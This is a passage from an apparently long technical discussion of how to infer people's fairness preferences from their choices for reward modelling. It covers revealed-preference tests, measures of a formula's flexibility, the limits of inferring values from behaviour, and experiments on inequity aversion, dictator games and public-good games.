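In the other setting, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The predictions were at least 95% correct, but some of the weights were wrong. For an agent with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the method inferred a concern for sustainability that the agent did not have. This is the fixed-sum problem again, and it shows that accurate predictions do not prove that the weights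 are right.

To use this method for fairness, a developer could ask one group of raters which split is better for the first person and another group which split is fairer, then estimate how each individual weighs the two. The developer would not have to choose between gaps, shares and totals, but would need to change or check several assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not allow negative weights, so their model cannot represent spite. In their model, personal needs and goals only break ties between equally good options, so the developer would have to add self-interest as a value.

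They also assume that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, though they point out that fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. If raters disagree about this, the fairness reward has the same pooling problem as Dana and Eli's. Finally, the agents were simulated and behaved as the model assumes, and the researchers estimated the weights from the agents' exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour.

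### Why a person values an outcome

Dividing the reward into named values still leaves out the reasons behind them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a utility number can show how much somebody values an outcome but not why. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A system that observes her choice may conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would have no basis for inferring that she also wants to avoid the flu in other ways.

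He proposes to model the value of an outcome o as its value for its own sake, r(o), plus its effect on other things the person cares about. In a simple case with one such thing, x, the formula amounts to

$$V(o) = r(o) + \big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]$$

where the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. If Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing. A reward that recorded only the 6 would get this wrong.

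The argument also applies to fairness, although de Font-Reaulx does not discuss it. Suppose a worker divides a bonus (5, 5) instead of (7, 1) because she thinks this raises the chance of her colleague's help next week from 20% to 80%. If the help is worth 5 coins to her, sharing gains her an expected 3 coins and costs her 2. If the colleague had already resigned, she would have no reason to share, but someone who values equality for its own sake would still divide the bonus evenly.

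A model that separates self-interest from fairness can make the same mistake. If it includes only the split, it will count the worker's investment in her colleague as a fairness preference. The methods in the previous section do better because they calculate each action's consequences, but only if the model includes next week's help and the worker's beliefs about it are correct. De Font-Reaulx suggests adding networks of beliefs and reasons to IRL, but does not test this on data. For now, it is more practical to collect some choices in which the other person is anonymous and the chooser will never meet them again.

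### When one reward is enough

A single reward is adequate when the system will face the same kinds of people in the same roles as the raters, and nobody will need to change how much weight it gives to other people's outcomes. For example, a company predicting how customers will react to different ways of sharing a discount gains little from estimating their α and β. It can train a flexible model on past reactions and retrain it when conditions change. A single reward also does little harm when an option affects only the person choosing, because there is no social part to separate.

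A single reward is not enough if raters repeat their own answers much more consistently than the pooled rate implies, or if the preferred option changes with the number of answers each person gives. Preferences that shift when the instructions assign a different role are another warning sign. Developers can check for this before training by giving each version of the instructions to half of the raters. The clearest sign comes from changing only the recipient. If the model predicts well for the old recipient and poorly for the new one, it has probably treated concern for a particular person as part of what the chooser wants for themselves.

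## Checking that the fairness term could be proved wrong

A fairness term can explain almost any choice if the analyst may adjust it after seeing the data. Suppose Ann divides a bonus with a colleague. If she gives half, the analyst concludes that she dislikes inequality. If she gives a tenth, the analyst concludes that she dislikes it a little, and if she gives nothing, that she must think the colleague did not deserve a share. This account fits whatever Ann does, so it does not help predict her next choice. An inferred utility is *testable* only if it rules out some of the choices people could make.

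An analyst can make the fairness term untestable by redefining the outcomes until the choices fit, by using a formula flexible enough to fit any choices, or by treating choices that don't fit as mistakes.

### Adding fairness to the description of an outcome

Expected utility theory can explain why Machina's mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets the treat, if the outcomes include both who gets it and how that child was chosen. Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 10 to either child getting the treat after a fair toss, but only 8 if she picks the child herself. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of 10 and picking a child has 8, so she can prefer the toss without violating any of the theory's axioms.

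The philosopher John Broome defends this move in *Weighing Goods* (1991). A child who loses without having had a chance suffers an unfairness as well as missing the treat. The unfairness is part of what happens to the child, so it belongs in the description of the outcome.

However, the same move can make any choices fit the axioms. Suppose someone chooses (5, 5) over (6, 2), (6, 2) over (8, 1), and (8, 1) over (5, 5). These choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity. But an analyst could treat "(5, 5) when (8, 1) was available" as a different outcome from "(5, 5) when (6, 2) was available", and the cycle would disappear. The psychologist Amos Tversky raised this concern in a 1975 critique of expected utility theory. The axioms restrict people's choices only after somebody has decided which outcomes count as the same.

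Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether the losing child had a fair chance is such a difference, but the year on the coin is not. This rule keeps the axioms from becoming empty, but somebody has to judge which preferences are rational, and people's choices don't settle that. The rule can also exclude differences that an analyst needs in order to predict someone's choices. A superstitious person, for example, may care about the year on the coin.

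For inference, the practical remedy is to write down the list of outcomes before collecting the data and then keep to it. Suppose the list for the mother records who gets the treat and whether the children had equal chances. If the treat is worth a to her when her daughter gets it and b when her son does, and equal chances add a bonus f, then

$$V(\text{toss}) = \frac{a+b}{2} + f$$

Suppose b is 8 and she stops tossing the coin once the daughter likes the treat so much that a exceeds 12. When a is 12, tossing the coin and giving the daughter the treat are equally good, so 10 + f = 12 and f is 2. With f fixed, the model makes predictions that could turn out to be false. When a = 20, it predicts that she will toss the coin if b = 17 (20.5 against 20) and give the treat to her daughter if b = 15 (19.5 against 20). It also predicts that she will never choose a 60:40 lottery, which has no bonus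 and is worse than giving the treat outright to the child with the higher value. If the same model were applied to Tom, his wish to keep a 90% chance of the kidney would refute it.

A longer list would weaken these predictions. If the list recorded each child's exact chance, no two lotteries would share an outcome, and the analyst could give every lottery whatever value the data required. Longer lists also create gambles that nobody can offer, such as giving the daughter the treat "after a fair toss" for certain, so the analyst cannot check the axioms on those choices.

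Andreoni and Miller define an outcome only by the payoffs to the chooser and the recipient. They treat anonymity, the recipient's sex and the wording of the question as conditions of the experiment. Preferences may change with those conditions, but they should be consistent while the conditions stay the same. This allows for the effects of audiences and wording without letting the analyst invent a new outcome for each choice.

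The analyst should also say in advance where the theory applies. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, proposes that analysts list the situations and the possible outcomes in each before comparing theories. The analyst must then apply a theory to a whole group of situations or to none of the group. For example, an analyst who has said that a fairness formula covers ultimatum games cannot later exclude the games it predicts badly by deciding that those were about anger.

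### Testing whether any consistent utility fits

With fixed outcomes, an analyst who may use any sensible utility function still can't fit every set of choices. The *revealed-preference test* detects choices that no such function could produce, whatever its formula.

Suppose someone has 16 tokens to spend on coins for themselves and for another person. When their own coins cost 1 token each and the other person's cost 2, they buy 4 for themselves and 6 for the other person, which costs 4 + 12 = 16 tokens. When their own coins cost 2 and the other person's cost 1, they buy 6 for themselves and 4 for the other person, which costs 12 + 4 = 16 tokens.

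When the person chose (4, 6), the split (6, 4) would have cost only 14 tokens. They could have had (6, 5), which is better than (6, 4) for anyone who likes either person to get more coins, so they must prefer (4, 6) to (6, 4). But when they chose (6, 4), the split (4, 6) would also have cost 14 tokens, and they could have had (5, 6). By the same reasoning, they must prefer (6, 4) to (4, 6). No utility function that rises with both payoffs fits these two choices, however it combines altruism, equality and efficiency.

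The general rule is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). If someone chooses A when B is affordable, A is revealed preferred to B, and such preferences can form a chain. Under GARP, if a chain leads from A to B, the person must never choose B when A would have cost less. Afriat's theorem shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function, one that rises with every payoff, could have produced them.

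Violations can be small, so researchers measure how far each budget would have to shrink before the conflict disappears. In the example, shrinking both budgets from 16 to 14 tokens removes the conflict, so the efficiency index is 14/16, or 0.875. Andreoni and Miller treat an index below 0.95 as a serious violation.

Of Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects, 18 violated at least one of the axioms tested, but only three had an index below 0.95. These results would be weak evidence of consistency if random choices usually passed too, as they do in the two-budget example. A third of each budget line there lies inside the other budget, and a violation requires choosing from that third both times, so only one random chooser in nine fails. Andreoni and Miller's test is much stricter. In their simulation of 50,000 people choosing at random, 78% failed with the eight budgets most subjects faced, and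 95% failed with the eleven budgets used in the last session. A consistent person is therefore about 4.5 times as likely to pass as a random chooser with eight budgets, and about 19 times as likely with eleven.

People do fail tests of this kind. Andreoni and Miller cite experiments by Sippel in which 95% of subjects violated GARP when choosing among eight goods, such as Coca-Cola and video games. So people's consistency when they give money away is a real finding. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, repeated the test with a graphical task that collects many choices from each person. In the working-paper version, Kariv and Markovits (2005) report that standard demand theory accounts very well for the choices, although people's preferences range from perfectly selfish to concerned only with whoever has least.

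Passing the test does not show that a person cares about fairness. Someone who gives away a quarter of the tokens every time, without looking at what they are worth, never violates GARP, because a CES function with k close to 0 implies this rule. A spiteful person also passes, because on these budgets they keep everything, as an egoist would. The test can refute the claim that somebody has stable preferences over the two payoffs, but it cannot identify the motives behind those preferences.

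The GARP test also becomes weaker as the number of recipients grows, because each recipient's payoff acts as another good. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for consumer goods, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added, if the number of budgets stays fixed and prices continue to vary across goods. In the paper's two-budget illustration, the share falls from about 18% with two goods to 5% with three. This matters for the three-person version of the task, which Fisman and colleagues used to separate how much people give from how they divide money between two others. An analyst who adds recipients also needs to add budgets, and should first simulate random choosers to see how many would fail the test.

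### Counting what a formula rules out

A particular formula rules out more than GARP does, but how much it rules out depends on the questions asked. For example, if Charness and Rabin's formula has no limits on ρ and σ, it can't be contradicted by someone's choices between (5, 5) and (6, 2) and between (5, 5) and (5, 9). The first choice depends only on whether ρ is above 0.25, and the second only on whether σ is above 0, so the formula allows all four combinations of answers.

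We can add a choice between (5, 5) and (9, 3), where the even split is better only if ρ is above 0.67. The formula rules out taking (6, 2) over (5, 5) but refusing (9, 3), because ρ would have to be both below 0.25 and above 0.67. We can also add a choice between (5, 5) and (4, 9), where the even split is better if σ is below 0.2. The formula now allows 9 of the 16 possible sets of answers. Fehr and Schmidt's version allows only 3 for anyone with a positive α, because such a person always prefers (5, 5) to both (5, 9) and (4, 9).

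The economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by its hit rate minus what he called its *area*. The hit rate is the share of observed results that the theory allows, and the area is the share of possible results that it allows. A theory that allows everything has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, applies this measure to social preferences, using an experiment by Miettinen, Kosfeld, Fehr and Weibull. In the experiment, 96 subjects played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each subject stated whether they would cooperate as the first player, and how they would respond as the second player to cooperation and to defection, which gives eight possible plans.

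| Formula | Free parameters | Plans allowed, out of 8 | Hit rate | Hit rate minus area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 1 | 14% | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 3 | 22% | −0.16 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 3 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Charness and Rabin's form with ρ ≥ σ ≥ 0 | 2 | 4 | 56% | 0.06 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 3 | 55% | 0.18 |

*Homo moralis* describes a person who partly judges a plan by what they would earn if the other player followed it too. It does best mainly because it allows the most common plan, which is to cooperate first, return cooperation and punish defection. Altruism does worse than a theory that picked three plans at random would do on average, so a social-preference formula can fail.

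Removing the limits on ρ and σ makes Charness and Rabin's form more realistic but less testable. The unrestricted form includes both the version in the table and inequity aversion as special cases, so it allows at least six of the eight plans. Those six cover 93% of the subjects, but the score would be 0.18 at best. The unrestricted form is otherwise a sensible default, but an analyst who uses it needs a larger set of questions than this experiment provides.

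Assumptions about beliefs also affect the counts. Cueva assumes that every first player expects the second player to cooperate as often as the subjects actually did, 47% of the time after cooperation and 16% after defection. A selfish first player with those beliefs cooperates. A more pessimistic one would defect, and a third of the subjects planned to always defect. If the analyst leaves beliefs free, self-interest allows two plans with a hit rate of 47%, and its score rises to 0.22. This doesn't show that self-interest fits best, because the other formulas would also gain plans. But some of the support for inequity aversion, which also allows constant defection, may come from selfish people who expected little cooperation. Measuring beliefs separately, as Miettinen and colleagues did, prevents the analyst from choosing them to suit the theory.

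The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility. Altruism has one parameter and inequity aversion has two, but they allow the same number of plans. The BIC, the criterion that Stanley and colleagues used to rank formulas, misses such differences in flexibility because it penalises only the number of parameters. Cueva simulated choices by people who follow expected utility theory, then used the BIC to choose between that theory and a more flexible one with the same number of parameters. This method identified the correct theory only 48% of the time.

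Cueva's alternative penalises a formula for all the results it could have fitted. The score, for which lower is better, is

$$-\log P(\text{data} \mid \hat\theta) + \log \sum_{u} P(u \mid \hat\theta_u)$$

where the sum runs over every possible set of results u, and θ̂ᵤ are the parameters that would fit u best. In the prisoner's dilemma, a formula that could fit each of the eight plans perfectly would have a sum of 8. Its penalty of log 8 would leave it no better than a guess that treats all the plans as equally likely. With this measure, the choice in the simulation was right 99% of the time.

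The measure also works with the softmax rule, which gives every choice some probability and so rules nothing out. With softmax noise, *homo moralis* improved on the equal-likelihood guess by about 11%, and Charness and Rabin's restricted form improved on it by 0.2%. Inequity aversion, altruism and self-interest did worse than the guess. These results come from one game with 96 people, so they are more useful for showing how to run the comparison than for showing which motive is most common.

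### Fitting the formula to invented data

Counting the possible datasets that a formula fits exactly is uninformative when people can choose any amount on a continuous scale. A formula with a few parameters fits almost none of these datasets exactly, so its area is zero even if it comes very close to most of them. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) instead measures how close the formula comes to the possible datasets.

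1. Decide which data are conceivable, for example by requiring that people prefer more money to less.
2. Generate many random data sets that meet this requirement.
3. Fit the formula to each one, and divide its error by the error of a simple benchmark with no free parameters.
4. Average these ratios. The result is the formula's *restrictiveness*, which is 0 if it fits everything perfectly and 1 if it never improves on the benchmark.

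The researchers then compare this with the formula's completeness on real data. Zhu and colleagues used the same measure, which puts the benchmark at 0% and the best possible prediction at 100%. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that a formula could have high completeness because it captures a real pattern or because it can capture any pattern. A new parameter can only raise completeness and lower restrictiveness, so it is worth adding if the gain is large compared with the loss.

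Fudenberg and colleagues tested formulas for how people value gambles and play unfamiliar games. They did not test formulas for fairness, but their results for gambles show what to look for. A three-parameter version of prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and value money along a curve, had a completeness of 95% on real choices. But its restrictiveness was only 0.29, so it also achieved 71% of the possible improvement on invented choices. Removing the curve for money lowered completeness only to 91% and raised restrictiveness to 0.49. Keeping only the curve gave a restrictiveness of 0.81 but a completeness of 18%, so that version rules out many patterns of choice but predicts real choices poorly.

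For fairness, an analyst could do the same with Andreoni and Miller's budgets, using a selfish person who keeps everything as the benchmark. The result would depend on which invented data count as conceivable. If the invented people never pay to hurt anyone, the measure won't penalize a formula for being able to represent spite. Fudenberg and colleagues found that modest changes in how they drew the invented data moved the restrictiveness of prospect theory between 0.17 and 0.41, so reporting several versions is better than reporting a single number.

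A formula also rules out more if the analyst commits to likely values for its parameters. Einsiedler did this, again for gambles, by taking the parameters from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness and expected utility 85%, but a rival called disappointment aversion kept only 3%, so nearly all its success had come from fitting. The formulas alone excluded little, so most of what the theories ruled out was due to these parameter values. The same approach would work better for β than for α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, because published averages of α vary far more. Past research therefore supports a precise prediction only about how people behave when they are ahead.

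### Generosity as failed selfishness

All these tests assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Without that assumption, an analyst can explain a gift as a selfish person's mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, even if we know what the person would do in every situation.

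We can model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits if p(R) equals the observed behaviour. Suppose someone chooses (5, 5) when (10, 0) and (0, 10) are also available. The table shows four pairs that fit.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | Best split for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α = 0.8, β = 0.6 | Takes the best option | (5, 5) |
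| Reversed preferences | The same formula with a minus sign | Takes the worst option | (0, 10) |
| Failed selfishness | Own coins | Splits evenly, whatever it costs | (10, 0) |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Splits evenly, whatever the reward | None |

In the fairness row, the splits (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) are worth 4, 5 and −8. Reversing the signs makes (5, 5) the worst option, so a person who always takes the worst option still chooses (5, 5). More observations would not help, because each pair of utilities and choice rule can reproduce everything the person does. Watching the person with new partners, as Villin and Dimitrakakis propose, would not help either, because their proof assumes the softmax rule.

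Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does on a person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation cannot strongly favour the sensible explanation over the empty or reversed one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. Any program that produces a sensible pair needs only a few extra lines to run the planner on the reward and present the resulting behaviour as a fixed rule with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the sensible one. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

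The sensible pair is probably longer than the empty one, because it must also specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Mindermann and Armstrong support this last step with informal arguments, not a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible pair is shortest, but choosing a language for that reason would assume in advance that the sensible pair is correct.

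They argue that the analyst needs a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about rewards or planners that the analyst cannot get from observation. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. The softmax rule already contains one such assumption. Its probabilities depend on the difference in utility divided by τ, so they stay the same if the signs of both U and τ are reversed. The analyst excludes this reversed explanation by requiring τ to be positive, which assumes that people choose better options more often.

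Ruling out the possibility that subjects are selfish but make mistakes requires a further assumption about those mistakes. It is reasonable to assume that a selfish person's mistakes depend only on how much that person loses by them. Andreoni and Miller's data allow a test. In two of their questions, subjects divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to them if kept. They passed on 14.6 tokens on average when a passed token was worth 1 point to the recipient, and 19.4 when it was worth 2. Subjects lost 1 point for each token they passed in both questions, so a selfish person who made mistakes of this kind would pass on the same number on average in each.

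The gifts could also be explained by assuming that people are selfish but make more mistakes when the recipient gains more. This moves the concern for the recipient from the reward to the planner, and the two versions then predict the same gifts. They differ only in whether a gift counts as something the person wants or as a mistake, and observing more choices of this kind could not show which is right.

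*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an informal version of the argument, in which an agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch may override what the agent wants, free it to do what it wants, or change what it wants. Similarly, when players in a dictator game give more while somebody is watching, the amounts they give don't reveal whether the audience pressures selfish people into giving or anonymity tempts generous people into keeping the money.

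One reader of that post suggests watching how people learn. Someone who faces the same choice fifty times and comes to pick the same option reliably probably prefers it, even if their early choices were erratic. If gifts were mistakes, they should become rarer as people gain experience and see the results, and experimenters have tested for confusion in this way. This method too relies on an assumption, that learning brings people closer to what they want, but that is much weaker than assuming they choose well from the start. The method also cannot distinguish a preference from a habit that practice strengthens.

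Another reader objects that the framework may not apply. A retractable pen also behaves differently after somebody presses a button, but nobody asks what the pen wants. On this view, a person has a reward function only if they decide by predicting the consequences of their actions and choosing the ones they value most. Evidence about how people decide, such as what information they look at, could then rule out some planners that their choices alone cannot. The reply in the discussion is that many human values, especially unexamined ones, may be as unstable as the agent's buttons.

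Someone fitting a fairness formula can usefully state their assumptions about mistakes along with the results, and refit the model under at least one alternative set of assumptions. If β is positive only when the model assumes that τ is the same for everyone, or only when it assumes that all errors are random, the data support a positive β less than the size of the estimate suggests.

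## Testing the fitted values on new games and settings

A fairness formula can pass every test in the last section and still be useless for prediction, because an analyst may have fitted it to the same choices it is meant to explain. A harder test is to measure the parameters in one game and use them to predict what people do in another.

### How to run the test

1. Fit the parameters on one task, without looking at any data from the second.
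2. Write down what they imply for each person in the second task. Include any assumptions about what people expect others to do.
3. Make the same predictions with a selfish model and with a simple average, which assumes that everybody makes the most common choice.
4. Give each person somebody else's parameters at random and predict again.

The last step is necessary because a model can predict a group's behaviour correctly while being wrong about its members. Suppose 30 people in 100 have a β high enough to share, and 30 people do share. The group prediction is perfect, even if none of the people who shared had a high β. If shuffled parameters predict individuals as well as the fitted ones do, the fitted parameters contain no information about individuals.

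### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's evidence

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper described the population by four types.

| Share of people | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

Fehr and Schmidt chose their parameter values to match ultimatum games, then argued that the same values largely fit two market games and two public-good games. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, accused them of changing their parameters when new data required it.

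Shaked (2006) had already set out the details in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, anyone with β above 0.5 offers half in an ultimatum game, so a β of 0.55 or 0.9 fits those offers as well as 0.6. The other games put stricter conditions on β. In a public-good game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, and each unit paid in returns a units to every player, where a is less than 1. If everyone else pays in, a player who holds back one unit gains 1 − a and moves one unit ahead of the rest, so paying in is worthwhile only if β is at least 1 − a.

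In the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain, players could also pay to punish each other, and a was 0.4. Cooperation therefore required people with a β of at least 0.6. One of the market games required enough people with a β below about 0.83, so a value of 0.6 meets both conditions. Cooperation also required people with both a high α and a high β. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the two are positively correlated, although their ultimatum data could not show this. According to Shaked's *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), Fehr and Schmidt admitted that the other games influenced their choice of 0.6.

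In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) reply that they never claimed to have found the only distribution that fits. In their original paper, they called the test "rather crude" and asked for better ones. In three later papers on contracts, they used just two types, 60% selfish people and 40% with α = 2 and β = 0.6. They say they used two types because four made the mathematics too tedious, and that they kept the two types fixed across all three papers.

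They also defend predictions that don't depend on the mix of fair and selfish people. One is that an employer does better by promising a voluntary bonus than by paying a generous wage in advance. In their experiment, 88% of contracts were bonus contracts. The two-type model predicted the average effort well (5.4 predicted, 5.2 observed) but underpredicted the average bonus (6.2 predicted, 10.4 observed).

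Shaked is right that when data help choose a parameter, a good fit to those data shows only that the theory is compatible with them. In one case the fit was not even good, since the four types imply that almost nobody contributes to a public good without punishment, but only about 73% of people contributed nothing. Fehr and Schmidt showed that this criticism does not apply to predictions that hold for every α and β, such as the outcome of the market with competing proposers. But a selfish model predicts the same outcome, so predicting it correctly is not evidence that people care about fairness.

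Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behaviour by social norms that the presentation of the game triggers. Fehr and Schmidt rightly object that this can explain any result unless somebody says in advance which norm applies. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed, but Binmore and Shaked say in a rejoinder that nobody, including Eckel and Gintis, has disputed their facts. Much of the remaining dispute is about what the 1999 paper claimed, which more data cannot settle. We can test whether α and β describe individuals, but only if the same people play several games.

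### The same people in four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann ran that experiment in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2010; journal version 2011). At Royal Holloway, 72 people played four games, each with £20 at stake, and learned no results until the end. Eleven people's answers did not yield a clear α or β, which left 61 people.

Each person's α came from the smallest ultimatum offer they accepted. For β, people chose repeatedly between (20, 0) and an equal split (x, x), with x rising from 0 to 20. Someone indifferent between (20, 0) and (11.5, 11.5), for example, has β = 1 − 11.5/20 = 0.425.

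The distribution of α was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but the distribution of β was not, with 56% of people having a β of at least 0.5 compared with the assumed 40%. The two parameters were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α.

Blanco and colleagues then used these values to predict contributions to a public good. Each pound paid in returned 70p to each of the two players, so nobody with a β below 0.3 should have contributed. Twenty people had a β below 0.3, and 17 people in total contributed nothing, so the prediction for the group as a whole was close. The table shows who those 17 people were.

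| | Contributed nothing | Contributed something |
|---|---|---|
| β below 0.3 | 7 | 13 |
| β above 0.3 | 10 | 31 |

Only 7 of the 20 people behaved as predicted. If contributions had nothing to do with β, we would expect between 5 and 6 to do so. Predicting that people contribute exactly when their β is above 0.3 is right for 38 of the 61 people, or 62%. The selfish model, which predicts that nobody contributes, is right for 28%. But the simple average, which predicts that everybody contributes something, is right for 72%, so using each person's β made the predictions worse.

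Ultimatum offers gave a similar result. Excluding two people who offered more than half, the model predicted that 33 people would offer half, because their β was above 0.5. In total, 29 people did, but they were 18 of the 33 people with a high β (55%) and 11 of the 26 with a low one (42%). The difference between these rates is not statistically significant.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link between β and behaviour, since the difference of 12 percentage points in offers has a margin of error of about 25 points. But the theory's more specific predictions still fail. It predicts that people with a β above 0.5 will offer an even split and that people with a β below 0.3 will contribute nothing, whatever they expect others to do. Mistaken beliefs about others therefore cannot explain why 15 people in the first group offered less than an even split or why 13 in the second contributed.

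Blanco and colleagues also report one case in which the parameters helped to predict individuals' choices although the group prediction failed. Their prisoner's dilemma shows how a group prediction can fail. A player whose partner has already cooperated can cooperate too, which gives each of them 14, or defect, which gives the player 17 and the partner 7. Cooperating has a utility of 14 and defecting has a utility of 17 − 10β, so everyone with a β above 0.3 should cooperate. That is 67% of the sample, but only 38% cooperated. If the people with the highest β cooperated, β would rank individuals correctly even though the formula's threshold was too low.

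When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single α, β and noise level to everybody's choices, all three were significantly different from zero. A significant pooled estimate is therefore not evidence that the parameters will help predict individuals' choices. People are more consistent within one kind of game, as Andreoni and Miller found in their budget experiment. For now, an analyst should trust a person's fitted values mainly in situations that resemble the original task.

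### Confusion

Fitted values may fail to carry over to new games because the choices used to fit them had little to do with fairness. In a public-good game, people may contribute only because they don't understand that keeping the money pays more.

*Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants put coins into a "black box" that returned some amount of money. The experiment hid the other players, so participants didn't know that others' contributions affected this amount or that their own contributions benefited others. They contributed about as much as people did under the usual instructions. When the experimenters made the benefit to others more obvious, contributions went down.

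In a 2016 follow-up, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people knowingly play with computers. Participants fell into the same types as people playing with humans, including those who match what others contribute. Because people have no need to be fair to a computer, matching alone does not demonstrate a fairness preference.

One reply is that equal averages can have different causes. People with a black box have to experiment to find out what it does, whereas people who know the rules can work out that contributing loses money, and some may contribute anyway. In 2002, Houser and Kurzban, who also used computer partners, attributed only about half of contributions to confusion. In the same year, Goeree, Holt and Laury varied how much a contribution gave the other players while holding its cost to the giver fixed, and people contributed more when others gained more. As with Andreoni and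 Miller's tokens, confusion about one's own earnings would not explain this. Camerer's *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* (2013) defends the view that people often help others on purpose.

Evidence from experienced players does not settle the matter either. In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked say that fewer than half of inexperienced players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but about 90% do after ten or so trials. People may be learning where their interest lies, or fair-minded people may stop cooperating once selfish partners have exploited them. Fehr and Schmidt's theory allows for the second explanation, because a few selfish players can be enough to make everyone stop contributing.

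The practical control is to have the same person also play with a computer. If they contribute 4 coins out of 10 with a computer and 6 with people, only the extra 2 can come from concern for others. This assumes they are equally confused in both versions and don't treat the computer as a person.

### Wanting to look fair

Dictators give more when somebody is watching, but people also want to look fair to themselves. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) offered dictators a choice between option A, which paid (6, 1), and option B, which paid (5, 5), in dollars with the dictator's payoff first. About 74% chose B. Another group knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B, but not what the recipient would get. In half of the cases the payoffs were the same as before, and in the other half A paid (6, 5) and B paid (5, 1), so A was better for both people. Dictators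 could click a button for free to find out which case they were in.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes a clear prediction here. In the original choice, (5, 5) is better than (6, 1) if 5 > 6 − 5β, which means that β is above 0.2. Choosing A without looking is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 5\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 - \beta) = 6 - 3\beta$$

Someone with a β above 0.2 who looks will choose (5, 5) in one case and (6, 5) in the other, which is worth

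$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 - \beta) = 5.5 - 0.5\beta$$

This is larger exactly when β is above 0.2, so everybody who would choose (5, 5) when they know the payoffs should click the button. The formula predicts that about three quarters of dictators will click, and that the same share will choose (5, 5) when it is available. But only 56% clicked, and fewer than 40% of those facing the original payoffs chose (5, 5).

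The groups were small (19 and 32 people), and some people may not have bothered to click. But someone who would give up a dollar for equality should also be willing to press a button for it. The more natural reading is that many people dislike knowingly being unfair, but will take the larger amount if they can avoid knowing whether that is unfair.

Dana, Cain and Dawes found something similar in 2006. Dictators with $10 to divide could instead take $9 and leave, and the recipient would then never hear about the game. About a third of them left. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, leaving with (9, 0) is always worse than keeping (10, 0), because β is below 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite this experiment as evidence of a wish to be seen as altruistic, which their formula leaves out.

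To control for people's concern about their image, an analyst can let them decline, for free, to learn how their choices affect the other player, or let them leave the game without that player finding out, and check whether the fitted β still predicts their choices. If it doesn't, the estimate will overstate how generous they are when they can't see the person they harm.

### The options on offer

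*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested how far the chance to take money reduces giving. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. When dictators could only keep the extra money or pass some on, 71% gave something. When a different group could also take $1 from the recipient, 35% gave something. When dictators could take up to $5, 10% gave something, and on average they took about $2.50.

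Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, only dictators with a β above 0.5 give, so the share of people who give should be the same in all three versions. But an analyst would infer from the first version that 71% of people have a β above 0.5, from the second 35%, and from the third 10%. A purely selfish model doesn't fit the results either, because selfish dictators would have taken the full $5.

One explanation is that people judge an action by comparing it with the others available. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous option, but restrained when the dictator could have taken $5. If so, a fitted β measures a reaction to the list of options as well as to the payoffs. This includes the β values of Blanco and colleagues, whose list contained only equal splits and (20, 0).

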